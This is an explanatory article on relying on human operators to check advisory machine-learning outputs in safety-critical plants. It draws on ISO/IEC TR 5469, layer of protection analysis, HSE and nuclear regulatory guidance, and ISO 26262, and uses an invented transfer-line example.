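# Restricting machine learning to advisory roles with a human as the safety barrier

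## What does it mean to keep machine learning advisory and rely on a person for safety?

Machine learning software derives its behaviour from example data, whereas conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Organisations now use machine learning where a wrong output could injure someone, such as in refineries, hospitals and cockpits. A common way to manage the danger is to let the model only advise. The model produces a recommendation, and a person confirms or overrides it before a valve opens or a patient receives a drug. This human check is the barrier between a wrong output and an accident.

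Engineers often call this arrangement "human in the loop", a phrase with several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces one to aviation, where the person's job is to prevent unintended harm, and another to autonomous weapons, where the job is to authorise consequential actions. The same operator often does both jobs. Authorising an action determines who is accountable for it, but only preventing harm reduces accidents, and a safety engineer needs to know by how much.

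### Why engineers choose the arrangement

Conventional safety engineering starts from a specification, a written account of what the system must do in each situation, and engineers check the design and the tests against each statement in it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains that for a learned model the choice of training data takes the specification's place, so engineers have no individual statements to trace a behaviour back to. In ordinary software, engineers also try to design each protective measure so that they can verify it independently of the others. This is hard with a learned model, because training data added to fix one hazardous behaviour can disturb what the model had learned about a different hazard.

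Regulators and professional bodies describe the same difficulty. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, notes that engineers may struggle to describe learned behaviour fully through requirements. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), refers to a "gap" between AI methods and the methods that conventional safety standards recommend.

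Relying on a person seems to avoid these difficulties, because if an operator catches the model's bad outputs, nobody has to prove that the model produces none. EASA applies similar reasoning to software tools in aviation. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does need it if people rely on those outputs in safety-related work without such verification. The case for relying on an operator therefore depends almost entirely on whether the operator verifies the model's outputs fully and independently.

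*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) lists three technical alternatives to relying on a person: a conventional back-up function that takes over from the model, a supervising program that keeps the model's actions within safe limits, and several redundant models whose outputs a voting device combines. The first two work only if engineers can detect an unsafe condition or define the safe limits. For highly complex decisions they sometimes cannot, and then a human supervisor is the obvious candidate.

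The Bureau of Indian Standards text nevertheless cautions that a human in the loop sometimes fails to reduce risk to a suitable level and can add new risks. In its example, an automated car is driving carefully because there is black ice on the road. The driver cannot see the reason for the caution and takes control, which is dangerous. EASA likewise says that placing a human in the loop "is not enough".

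Relying on a person for safety moves the problem of verification from the model to the person's check, and someone still has to show how often that check fails.

### The terms of a safety claim

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system acting correctly when needed.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. At Buncefield, an English fuel depot that exploded in 2005, the hazard was petrol, and about 300 tonnes of it overflowed from one tank before it ignited. A safety function is an action that achieves or keeps a safe state for one specified hazardous event, such as closing the inlet valve once a tank is 95 per cent full. A safeguard is the equipment or person that carries out the action. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which British regulators and industry wrote after Buncefield, requires a safeguard to have at least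 a means of detecting the dangerous condition, a means of working out what to do, and a means of doing it in time, so a high-level alarm, which only detects the condition, is not enough by itself.

The same test is useful for judging a human check. An operator who sees only the model's recommendation and a confirm button can stop the action, but has no grounds for doing so because they cannot tell when the recommendation is wrong.

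The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safeguard fails when it is needed. A safeguard that fails one time in ten has a PFD of 0.1. The risk-reduction factor (RRF) is one divided by the PFD, in this case 10. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses this conversion to separate two classes of alarm. Credit is the RRF that a safety analysis allows for a safeguard, which can be lower than the safeguard's real performance. For example, when an alarm reaches the operator through the plant's ordinary control system, the fuel-storage guidance caps the credit for the whole response at 10.

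A separate HSE technical note explains that engineers use PFD for safeguards that face few demands, and a failure rate per hour for those in frequent or continuous use. A human check faces a demand, in the safety sense, only when the model's output is dangerously wrong, even though it looks like a safeguard in frequent use because the person acts on every output. An operator who has correctly confirmed 1,000 correct recommendations has therefore provided no evidence about the PFD.

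### Four forms of human check

"Human in the loop" covers arrangements that fail in different ways. Automation researchers have long graded these arrangements by how much the computer does unprompted. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces a ten-level scale. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next, the human has only a limited time to veto it. These two levels correspond to the first two forms below.

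**Confirming each output.** The system's output has no effect until a person approves it. This protects by defaulting to no action, so if the system recommends opening a valve and the operator is absent, distracted or undecided, the valve stays shut. When this safeguard fails, the failure looks like an ordinary approval, because the operator presses the usual button and the record shows that a competent person authorised the action.

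In some arrangements, the system acts by itself unless a person watching it intervenes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "on the loop", and uses "in the loop" for arrangements where a person approves each decision. Strictly, a model with a person on the loop is no longer only advisory, although organisations often describe both arrangements as human oversight. Because the system acts by default, the safeguard fails if the person does not intervene or does so too late. In a third arrangement, "over the loop", the person sets objectives and reviews overall performance, which may lead to a better model later but cannot stop a bad output as it happens.

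In one form of this arrangement, the model monitors the plant and a person acts when it issues a warning. TotalEnergies has piloted such a system, made by the automation company Honeywell, on the delayed coker at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, a unit that processes heavy oil residue (Control Global, *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery*, 2026). BIC Magazine, a trade publication, reports that the system forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarm incidents, which gave operators time to correct the process. These forecasts are encouraging, but calculating a miss rate also requires a count of the events the system failed to forecast. An operator can respond wrongly or too slowly to a warning, but this form is weakest when the model misses an event, because the operator may assume that no warning means the plant is safe.

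In one arrangement, the operator makes a decision before seeing the model's recommendation and then compares the two. Psychologists call this kind of procedure a cognitive forcing function, and according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), such procedures reduce over-reliance on AI. The arrangement can still fail if the operator correctly judges that the line is unsafe but gives way after seeing that the model disagrees. It can also fail if the operator and the model make the same mistake, which is harder to notice because their agreement looks like confirmation.

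*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) illustrates the effect of that second failure with a calculation. Suppose a person finds 80 per cent of hazards, an AI system finds 60 per cent, and people act on whatever either of them finds. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 per cent of hazards, compared with 20 per cent for the person alone. But if the AI system also misses every hazard that the person misses, together they still miss 20 per cent.

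### Errors of commission and errors of omission

Research on automation distinguishes two kinds of mistakes that people make with an unreliable aid: errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. Both fall under the original definition of automation bias by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes this definition, which describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

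*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Participants prescribed drugs using software meant to warn them of mistakes. When the software failed to raise an alert, they missed 28.7 per cent more prescribing errors than in a control condition without the software. They also acted on false alerts. Omissions outnumbered commissions by 13.5 per cent overall, but the difference was statistically significant only for simple tasks with interruptions, so the experiment is weak evidence that either kind is more common in general.

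The kind of error an operator makes depends partly on how designers word the model's output. Suppose a downstream drain valve has been left open and the model has not detected it. If the screen shows "safe to open" and the operator opens the line, that is an error of commission. If the screen shows a message only when the model finds a problem, opening the line is an error of omission. The physical accident is the same, but to prevent the first error the operator needs a reason to doubt a positive statement, and to prevent the second, a reason to go and look when there is no statement.

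Omission can also be a problem where nobody intended the model to have a safety role. The fuel-storage guidance treats software that reminds operators when a tank-filling operation is about to reach its stop time as useful, but does not count it as a separate layer of protection, since it relies on the same operator who has to stop the transfer. The guidance also recommends that analysts look for sites where the operator has come to rely on the "assist" function to know when to act. At those sites the software is still formally advisory, but the operator takes the absence of a reminder to mean that filling can continue.

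### The transfer-line example

An invented example shows the size of the task. A chemical plant moves liquid between vessels through a transfer line. Before each transfer, a model examines the plant's data and tells the operator whether the line is safe to open. The operator confirms or overrides the model's advice, and the valve moves only on confirmation. The numbers that follow are also invented.

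The plant consults the model 1,000 times a year. Once in every 1,000 times, the recommendation is dangerously wrong: it reads "safe" when opening the line would cause an accident. (The opposite mistake, advising against a safe transfer, costs production time, and the example ignores it.) The fuel-storage guidance calculates how often a human slip starts an accident by multiplying the number of times a year that someone does the task by the probability of error. The same multiplication works for the model:

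1,000 recommendations a year × 0.001 = 1 dangerous recommendation a year

Suppose the company can tolerate one such accident in a hundred years, a frequency of 0.01 a year. If nothing else protects the plant, the human check has to make up the whole difference:

Required RRF = 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100, which means a PFD of no more than 0.01

Over a century, the operators would face about 100 dangerous recommendations and could miss only one. That factor of 100 is ten times the most that the fuel-storage guidance allows for an alarm response through the ordinary control system. The target is also lenient. For a tank explosion that kills one person, the guidance's risk table starts at a frequency of one in 10,000 a year, and even there the company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. With that target, the check would need a factor of at least 10,000. These figures assume that nothing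 else protects the plant. An independent shut-off device or a pressure-relief system would lower the demand on the operators.

Operators rarely see the dangerous error, because on average 999 of every 1,000 recommendations do not contain it. If five crews share the work equally, each crew meets a dangerous recommendation about once in five years, and nothing on the screen distinguishes it from the others. The operators' authority to refuse a recommendation does not establish that they can reduce the risk by a factor of 100 under these conditions, so that ability has to be measured.

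Three problems can weaken a person as the safety barrier. The first is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to do nothing when the system gives none, instead of checking for oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The second is that attention fades when errors are rare. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch an error when the aid has generally been reliable, other tasks compete for their attention and the shift is nearly over. The third is a loss of independence, which occurs when the person tends to fail in the same cases as the model, for example because both rely on one faulty level gauge. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes measuring this loss by comparing how often a checker misses the model's own errors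 with how often it misses errors that testers planted separately.

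## Does an advisory role place the model outside the safety function?

To avoid measuring how often its operators miss errors, a company can argue that the model lies outside the safety function because it only gives advice and a person makes every decision. If that were right, the rules for safety functions would not apply to the model, and nobody would need to show how often it is wrong.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is the natural place to check this argument. Established functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it, so TR 5469 offers engineers a provisional way to sort AI components by their role. It presents this scheme only as an example.

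### Usage levels and technology classes

The scheme in clause 6.2 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text grades a component on two scales. One of them, the usage level, describes the component's role in relation to an electronic safety system, such as a sensor, a logic unit and a shut-off valve that together prevent an overflow.

| Usage level | Role of the AI component | Invented example at the transfer line |
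| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Works in a safety-relevant system that can act on its output automatically | A model closes the inlet valve when it predicts an overflow |
| A2 | Works in a safety-relevant system, but cannot trigger an automatic decision | A model looks for faults in the shut-off system's sensors and reports them to a technician |
| B1 | Helps engineers during development only, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write the shut-off logic |
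| B2 | Helps engineers during development only, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps to design an alarm display |
| C | Has no part in the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model schedules transfers, which changes how often the shut-off system has to act |
| D | Has no part in the safety function and no effect on it, because engineers have segregated it | A model forecasts production on a separate computer |

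The technology class describes how well engineers can assure a component. In Class I, they can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra design and testing methods that reduce the risk enough. In Class III, they know of no such methods. One product can contain components of different classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

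TR 5469 combines the two scales in a table. Existing standards are enough for any Class I component, and existing risk-reduction concepts are enough for anything at Level D. For a Class II component at levels A1 to C, the company has to assemble an "appropriate set of requirements" from those concepts and from the methods that TR 5469 reviews. A Class III component at the same levels has no accepted route.

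So a company gains less than it might expect by arguing that its model belongs at Level C rather than Level A2. A Class III model has no accepted route at either level. A Class II model needs a set of requirements at both, although they may well be lighter at Level C. A footnote also restricts Levels A1 to C to models that finish learning before they enter service. If the transfer-line model kept retraining itself on the operators' confirmations, it would fit only at Level D.

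### Why an advisory model could be A2 or C

A1 differs from A2 in that the system can act on the AI's output automatically, while A2 differs from C in that the AI is part of the safety function. Calling the AI "advisory" establishes only that the system cannot act on its output automatically. If a valve moves only when an operator confirms, the AI's use is not A1, but it could still be A2 or C.

The model could reasonably be classed as Level A2 or Level C. ISO and IEC's example for A2 is a diagnostic, which identifies a problem without acting on it, and a message that the line is safe or unsafe to open is much like a diagnosis. Their example for C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The model would fit this closely if it ran on a computer with no connection to the shut-off system and influenced safety only through how often someone opens the line when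 they should not.

Two notes in the clause help decide between them. Note 2, attached to A2, allows the evaluation to vary depending on whether the diagnostic is critical to maintaining functional safety or only one minor contributor among many. Note 3, attached to C, covers AI techniques that "clearly" provide additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. Under both notes, the engineer has to assess how a failure of the AI would affect the risk, which is a separate question from whether a person presses the button.

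A company could also avoid the classification scheme by calling the advice "information for end users", but it would then have nothing to cite in its place. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, recognises such information as the last of three steps for reducing risk, after inherently safe design and after guards and protective devices. TR 5469 covers only the second step and provides no method for using AI to inform users.

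### The person as supervisor

Clause 8.2 describes a "supervisor" that validates or approves a system's automated decisions. This is normally a technical control function, but a human can also take the role, either by intervening in critical situations or by acknowledging the system's decisions, which is what the transfer-line operator does.

The same clause contains the earlier warning that a human in the loop may not reduce risk enough and can even increase it, for example when a driver takes over from a car that is rightly being cautious on black ice. A supervisor can also fail by doing nothing. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, recalls at least two fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle and the driver, who was supposed to be monitoring it, did not react.

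The black-ice mistake has an equivalent at the transfer line, and it is easy to leave out of the calculation. Suppose the line is in a dangerous state at 20 of the year's 1,000 transfer requests. The model correctly warns the operator at 19 of them and wrongly reads "safe" at one. Each correct warning gives the operator an opportunity to override good advice, perhaps because the gauges look normal and a shipment is late. The company can tolerate 0.01 accidents a year, so even if the operators caught every wrong "safe", they could override at most one correct warning in 1,900:

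0.01 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 1,900

The plant could remove this risk by making the model's warning lock the valve, so that the operator could refuse a transfer but never force one. But the system would then act on the model's output automatically, which would move the model from A2 to A1.

TR 5469 is less helpful on how to make a human supervisor good enough. It suggests giving the operator a second system, such as a "what if" simulator, that shows the likely outcomes of a decision. The clause puts this aid at Level C or D. That seems right if the operator would catch enough errors without the simulator. If the operator needs it to notice that the advice is wrong, its failure is critical to the risk, and by the wording of Note 3 the simulator does not belong at Level C. For further guidance, clause 8.2 refers engineers to clause 10.2.3, which covers only technical supervisors.

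### A test for whether the advice is part of the safety function

TR 5469 uses definitions from IEC 61508, which allow people to perform safety functions. Functional safety depends on electronic safety-related systems "and other risk reduction measures", and a safety function can use either. ISO and IEC conclude that non-technical functions are "explicitly included" and that functional safety has to consider human factors. An operator's refusal to open a valve can therefore be a safety function.

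If the plant meets its target only because operators refuse dangerous transfers, somebody should have designated the equipment that lets them do so as a safety-related system. A company could reply that the definition begins with the words "designated system" and that it never designated the operator's screen, but that doesn't show the designation was unnecessary.

Note 3 suggests a practical test, which assumes that the operator follows every recommendation and that the model fails as badly as it plausibly could. If the plant still meets its risk target, the advice is outside the safety function. Otherwise, the safety claim relies on a person catching the model's errors, and everything the person needs to catch them is part of the safeguard.

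This test also keeps the safety function from expanding without limit, because the safeguard includes only the things that must work for the company's risk calculation to hold. Many things influence an operator, including the clock on the wall and a phone call from the dispatcher, and it would be absurd to treat all of them as safety equipment.

A more serious objection is that the model cannot have made the plant less safe, because it only adds information to the gauges the operators already used. This assumes that they still check the gauges as carefully as before. The prescribing experiment described earlier is evidence that they may not, since participants missed more errors when the software gave no warning than when they had no software. The company can still claim that its operators check as carefully as they used to, but it has to show this, which makes their checking part of the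 safety claim.

### Applying the test to the transfer line

In the original example, the plant has no other protection. If the operators follow every recommendation, accidents are 100 times as frequent as the company can tolerate, so the advice fails the test even without assuming a worse model failure. The safety function here is refusing a dangerous transfer, and the operators have to perform it.

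When a human is the safety barrier, the safeguard includes the operator, the gauge that would reveal the danger, the screen that shows the reading, and the time between the model's recommendation and the deadline for confirming it. A screen that freezes on an old tank level is a failed safety device, even if the plant bought it as ordinary office equipment. Training and staffing also count, because a crew that never learned to read the gauge cannot perform the safety function.

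Whether the model is outside the safety function depends on how the operator checks its recommendations. If the operator checks them against a separate gauge, the model can cause a dangerous situation but plays no part in preventing the accident. If the operator instead relies on a confidence score that the model also produces, the model is part of the safeguard too. TR 5469 mentions uncertainty wrappers, which are software that estimates the quality of an AI decision and can help a person judge whether it is valid. An operator who relies on such an estimate makes the wrapper part of the safeguard, so someone has to show that the estimate is low when the recommendation is wrong. TR 5469 also warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving answers that are wrong but confident.

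TR 5469 lists four things designers should consider about automatic monitors: which AI faults the monitor can detect, how those faults appear during operation, how well different monitors perform, and what can be done after detection. These considerations could also apply to a human monitor. For example, if a stuck level gauge supplies both the model and the operator's screen, the operator cannot detect the fault by reading the screen more carefully.

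Now suppose the plant installs a conventional safeguard: a pressure sensor with its own logic unit and its own valve, which shuts the line whatever the model and the operator have done. Engineers have shown that it has a factor of 100. With one dangerous recommendation a year, and operators who follow all of them, the result is

1 × 0.01 = 0.01 accidents a year

The plant meets its target with no credit for the operators, and the advice looks like a bonus.

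However, the shut-off system faces only one demand a year because the model correctly identifies the other 19 dangerous states. If a fault made the model read "safe" every time, and the operators continued to follow it, the shut-off system would face demands at a rate of 20 a year:

20 × 0.01 = 0.2 accidents a year

That is one accident every five years, or 20 times the target. The model's failure is still critical to the risk, so the plant has not satisfied Note 3 even though it has a good shut-off system. Plant management could argue that somebody would notice such a fault quickly, but that person would then be part of the safety claim.

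With a factor of 2,000, the shut-off system would hold the expected frequency to 0.01 accidents a year even if the model never gave another warning. The advice would then be a useful bonus, reducing the frequency to 0.0005 a year, or one accident in 2,000 years, while the model worked normally. This is a fair case for Level C, provided that the shut-off system and the model read different gauges. If they shared a gauge, one fault could both mislead the model and disable the protection against its advice. Level D would still be wrong, because the advice affects how often the shut-off system has to act.

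Many plants will probably fall between these cases. If the shut-off reduced accidents by a factor of only 10, the plant would expect 0.1 accidents a year from the model's usual errors, and the operators would have to reduce that by another factor of 10. They would then be part of the safety function despite the conventional safeguard, and the company would have to consider how much credit IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, allows for an operator's action.

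### Criticism of the concepts in TR 5469

Ladkin's main objection is to TR 5469's description of an AI system. In the passage he analyses, a conventional algorithm queries a model that holds knowledge, so the model works as a kind of oracle. His counterexample is a modified F-15 on which NASA tested a neural network that adjusted the flight controls, partly so the pilot could keep flying with damaged control surfaces. The network's output is a command to the aircraft, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that the scheme does not fit adaptive control, one of the earliest uses of machine learning in safety-critical systems. He also complains that TR 5469 does not define "model" and "algorithm", although both terms are central to it.

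Part of this criticism no longer applies to the published text of TR 5469, which defines "AI model" and pairs the model with its parameters. The passage Ladkin quotes pairs it with an algorithm. His point about adaptive control is harder to dismiss, although TR 5469 discusses elsewhere how to limit a controller's commands.

The picture of an oracle fits an advisory model quite well, since the operator asks whether the line is safe and the model answers. More importantly, Ladkin points out that a model's answers can be among the causes of a hazard. Whatever usage level the company has chosen, the hazard analyst therefore needs to know which questions people will ask and whether the model answers them accurately. When a person checks the answers, the analyst also needs to know how often that person acts on a wrong one.

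Ladkin proposes that engineers assess whether a model is "traceable", meaning that it can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies its answer. He imagines a model for medical scans that lists the anatomy it has identified, so that a doctor can check the list. A transfer-line model could similarly report its estimates that the drain valve is closed and the receiving tank is 60 per cent full. An operator can check those statements, but would have nothing specific to check if the model reported only "safe".

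TR 5469 is informative, so no company has to follow it. But Ladkin notes that courts and other organisations treat even informative IEC documents as a guide to what the profession considers good practice. A company that writes "Level C" in its safety case should therefore expect to defend the choice after an accident, however the law classifies the system.

### The standards in preparation

ISO and IEC are replacing TR 5469 with a series called ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing cross-industry functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. Experts from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety are drafting the series jointly, according to a BSI notice. Part 1 will contain requirements, which TR 5469 does not. Engineers are meant to use it together with the applicable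 functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project record from DIN, the German standards body. Part 2 will contain guidance and part 3 examples. The vote on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. National bodies can still ask for substantial changes at this fairly early stage.

The published scope covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a development tool. It does not separately list a person who protects against an AI system, so companies may have to work out for themselves where this arrangement belongs.

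IEC 61508 is closer to a new edition, which will replace the one from 2010. The final vote on the new part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, although IEC (2026) still lists the document as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new part 1 clarifies how AI and human factors fit into its scope, but it limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance. In a mailing-list post, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Ladkin (2022) wrote that the treatment of human factors, which he had helped to write, consists largely of explicit references to existing literature. A company that uses the new edition will therefore have to consider its operators when it analyses hazards, but it will need another source for calculating how much risk they remove.

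## How much credit do established safety methods give to a human action?

If the transfer line's shut-off has a factor of only 10, the operators have to supply another factor of 10 for the plant to meet its target of 0.01 accidents a year. Process engineers usually assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten, which would supply that factor. The same figure can be used for operators who confirm a model's recommendations only if certain conditions are met. The nuclear, car and aircraft industries also credit people with preventing accidents, and their experience helps to explain why these conditions exist.

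### Layer of protection analysis

Process companies use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to check whether a plant has enough safeguards. The analyst estimates how often something starts an accident sequence, multiplies that frequency by the PFD of each safeguard, and compares the result with the target. For the transfer line, with one dangerous recommendation a year and the shut-off and the operators each failing one time in ten, the calculation would be

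1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 accidents a year

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, so LOPA counts only independent protection layers. According to *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), such a safeguard must work whatever caused the event and whether or not other safeguards fail, and it must be capable of doing the job fast enough. The company must maintain it, prove that it achieves the claimed PFD, and document and audit all of this. The paper also reports that human error is so hard to estimate and measure that some companies give operators no credit.

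These conditions exclude some apparent safeguards. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives no credit to operators for correcting their own mistakes, because whatever caused a mistake, such as fatigue or a faulty instruction, may still be present when it needs correcting. The paper also excludes an alarm that sounds through the plant's ordinary control system if the analyst has already counted that system as a safeguard.

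British regulators have been stricter still. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, describes HSE specialists' reviews of companies' claims, including those from fuel depots after Buncefield. HSE would refuse credit if the operator relied on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm display, or had other demands on their time. Taken literally, the second condition would disqualify most control-room operators. The fuel-storage guidance is more lenient and allows some credit for a response through the ordinary control system. Chambers also found that claims often covered only detecting a hazard, not the action that was supposed to follow.

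### Where the factor of 10 comes from

HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action when needed. It considers 0.01 the best achievable, and only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps them under review. Without the shut-off, the transfer line's operators would have had to reduce the risk by a factor of 100, which requires a failure probability of 0.01.

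The factor of 10 is also a regulatory boundary. If a company claims a factor of up to 10 for an alarm and the operator's response, HSE expects more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than for an ordinary alarm. Above 10, the sensor, the alarm, the operator and whatever the operator uses to stop the process become a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic shut-off, and the company has to manage it under IEC 61511. HSE's alarm guidance does not say what reliability a company should assign to the operator, and it warns that methods for estimating human error need expert users.

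For alarms with a safety role, HSE refers companies to EEMUA 191, an industry guide from EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment. EEMUA (2024) has since issued a fourth edition. In HSE's summary, such an alarm should look different from all others, have the highest priority and stay on view while it is active. The operator should have a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". The company should also state how much work it expects the operator to handle and verify that claim.

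Even an operator who meets these conditions is only part of the safeguard. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether the operator and alarm together succeed nine times in ten, because the instrument may be faulty or someone may have disabled the alarm. Sometimes two operators must both respond correctly. If each independently succeeds nine times in ten, the pair succeeds only 81 per cent of the time, which is too low for a risk reduction factor of 10 even with perfect equipment.

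### Time limits and drills

Bridges and his co-authors, who are process-safety consultants, calculate whether an operator can respond fast enough. They start from the process safety time, the time available before a deviation causes the accident. The operator usually has no more than half of that time to respond. The operator's time limit must also be more than 10 minutes if the response requires going out into the plant, or more than 5 minutes if everything happens in the control room.

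The analyst then adds up the time needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it. For the decision, Bridges and colleagues allow 5 minutes if the signal is unambiguous and the operator needs little or no diagnosis, and 10 minutes for a complex unit where the operator has to work out the cause. Both figures assume the operator has a troubleshooting guide. If the fault is novel, LOPA gives no credit for the response, however much time is available.

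As an invented example, suppose a tank will overflow 40 minutes after an alarm, so the operator's deadline is 20 minutes. Noticing the alarm takes 1 minute, the decision 10, and closing a valve in the plant 6, for a total of 17 minutes. The response passes. An analyst could then accept a PFD of 0.1 on expert judgement alone, but only if four further statements are all false:

- The operator has less than 15 minutes.
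- The operator has no explicit criteria and instructions.
- The response involves several people.
- Nothing shows whether the response is working.

If any of them is true, the company needs a calculation or its own test data. The calculation starts from a lowest error rate of 0.0008 and multiplies it by penalties for poor conditions and by a practice factor:

Practice factor = (250 ÷ n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n ÷ 1,000)²

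Here n is the number of times a year that an operator performs or rehearses the response. With one rehearsal a year, the factor is about 27, and the PFD is 0.022 if everything else is ideal. High stress and slight fatigue each double the PFD. Together they raise it to 0.088, just below the 0.1 limit above which Bridges and colleagues allow no credit. But they also multiply the error rate by 20 for inaccurate procedures, and they describe that level of inaccuracy as normal for the process industry. This penalty alone raises the PFD from 0.022 to 0.44. A well-run site can therefore reach a PFD of 0.1, but an average site may not.

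They consider it better to test the operators. At plants belonging to three companies, a supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing a critical alarm and timed the response. The plants ran 98 of these drills, covering 12 alarm responses, and every operator gave the correct response in time. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, and the deadlines ranged from 10 to 30 minutes.

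These results are good evidence that the operators knew what to do, but weaker evidence for a particular PFD. Some responses were drilled only five times, and an operator who fails one time in ten would pass all five drills 59 per cent of the time. Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the observed error rate to allow for the stress of a real event, but this has no effect when no errors were observed. The drills also did not measure how often operators fail to notice an alarm, because the card told them that one had sounded.

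Equipment often gets more credit than a human action and costs little. A captive key, for example, is a lock that releases the key to one valve only when another valve is in the safe position. Bridges and colleagues credit it with a factor of 100, ten times what they give an operator, and estimate that it costs $500 to $1,000.

### Nuclear plants and the first 30 minutes

Nuclear regulators are wary of relying on quick human responses. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. Its *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains that a plant should need no human intervention for about 30 minutes after operators receive an indication that a safety system is needed. Western European regulators have a similar rule for reactors, but they count from the initiating event. The International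 Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions out in the plant.

Suppose a crew would be ready to act after 12 minutes and would need 8 more to carry out the action, so it would probably finish at minute 20. Under ONR's rule, the analyst may only assume that the action begins at minute 30 and ends at minute 38. If the plant needs the safety system running by minute 35, the analyst can't credit the crew's action, and the system has to start automatically.

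The 30-minute period is a design principle, and ONR acknowledges that it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they may be stressed and face many alarms without yet understanding the situation. The period applies to the cautious analysis of the faults that a plant must be able to withstand. In probabilistic studies, analysts can instead use their best estimate of the operators' timing.

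ONR also expects designers to prevent operators from switching off a safety system that is responding correctly, while still letting them start one. Locking the transfer-line valve whenever the model gives a warning would follow the same principle.

Some actions can earn credit sooner. ONR's example is a crane driver who hears an alarm. The driver is already engaged in the task, only a few faults are possible, and the correct action is always to stop the crane.

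The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts more weight on demonstration. Under its review plan, NRC (2016), a company that claims credit for a human action has to show that the time available exceeds the time required. If the difference is less than 30 minutes, NRC staff examine the claim more closely. All the plant's crews then perform the action in real time in a full simulator, and each has to finish with time to spare. If the company cannot make the action succeed, it should consider automation. The company also has to monitor the operators' ability to perform the action for as long as it claims the credit.

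Official time limits can become outdated. ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) set the times that American designers had to meet before they could claim credit for an operator's action. NRC later warned that those times had been validated on analogue controls and might be wrong for digital control rooms. The current edition, American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), contains methods for calculating, validating and tracking such times. British rules may also change. In *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), ONR said it expected to publish revised principles in December 2026.

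### Drivers and controllability

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, car makers judge the controllability of each failure, meaning how likely the driver or other people involved are to avoid harm when it happens. They do not normally multiply by a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for the driver.

| Class | Meaning | People able to avoid harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
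| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99 per cent |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90 per cent, but fewer than 99 |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90 per cent |

The engineer combines this class with the severity of the possible injuries and how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. The result is an integrity level from A to D, which determines how rigorously the company has to develop the system. For the most severe injuries in the most common driving situations, a C3 failure requires level D, a C2 failure level C and a C1 failure level B. A C0 failure needs no integrity level. The driver's assumed skill therefore lowers the standard that the equipment has to meet.

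The thresholds resemble the figures from the process industry. If 90 per cent of drivers can avoid harm, one in ten cannot, which looks like HSE's typical figure for an operator. The 99 per cent threshold corresponds to HSE's best figure. However, the ISO 26262 thresholds are percentages of drivers, while a PFD is the proportion of occasions on which a safeguard fails, and a driver who cannot control a failure may be unable to control it every time. The standard also assumes that the driver is fit to drive, holds a licence and obeys the law. Someone holding the steering wheel usually feels the car pull to one side, a physical warning that a person reading a recommendation on a screen does not get.

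### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

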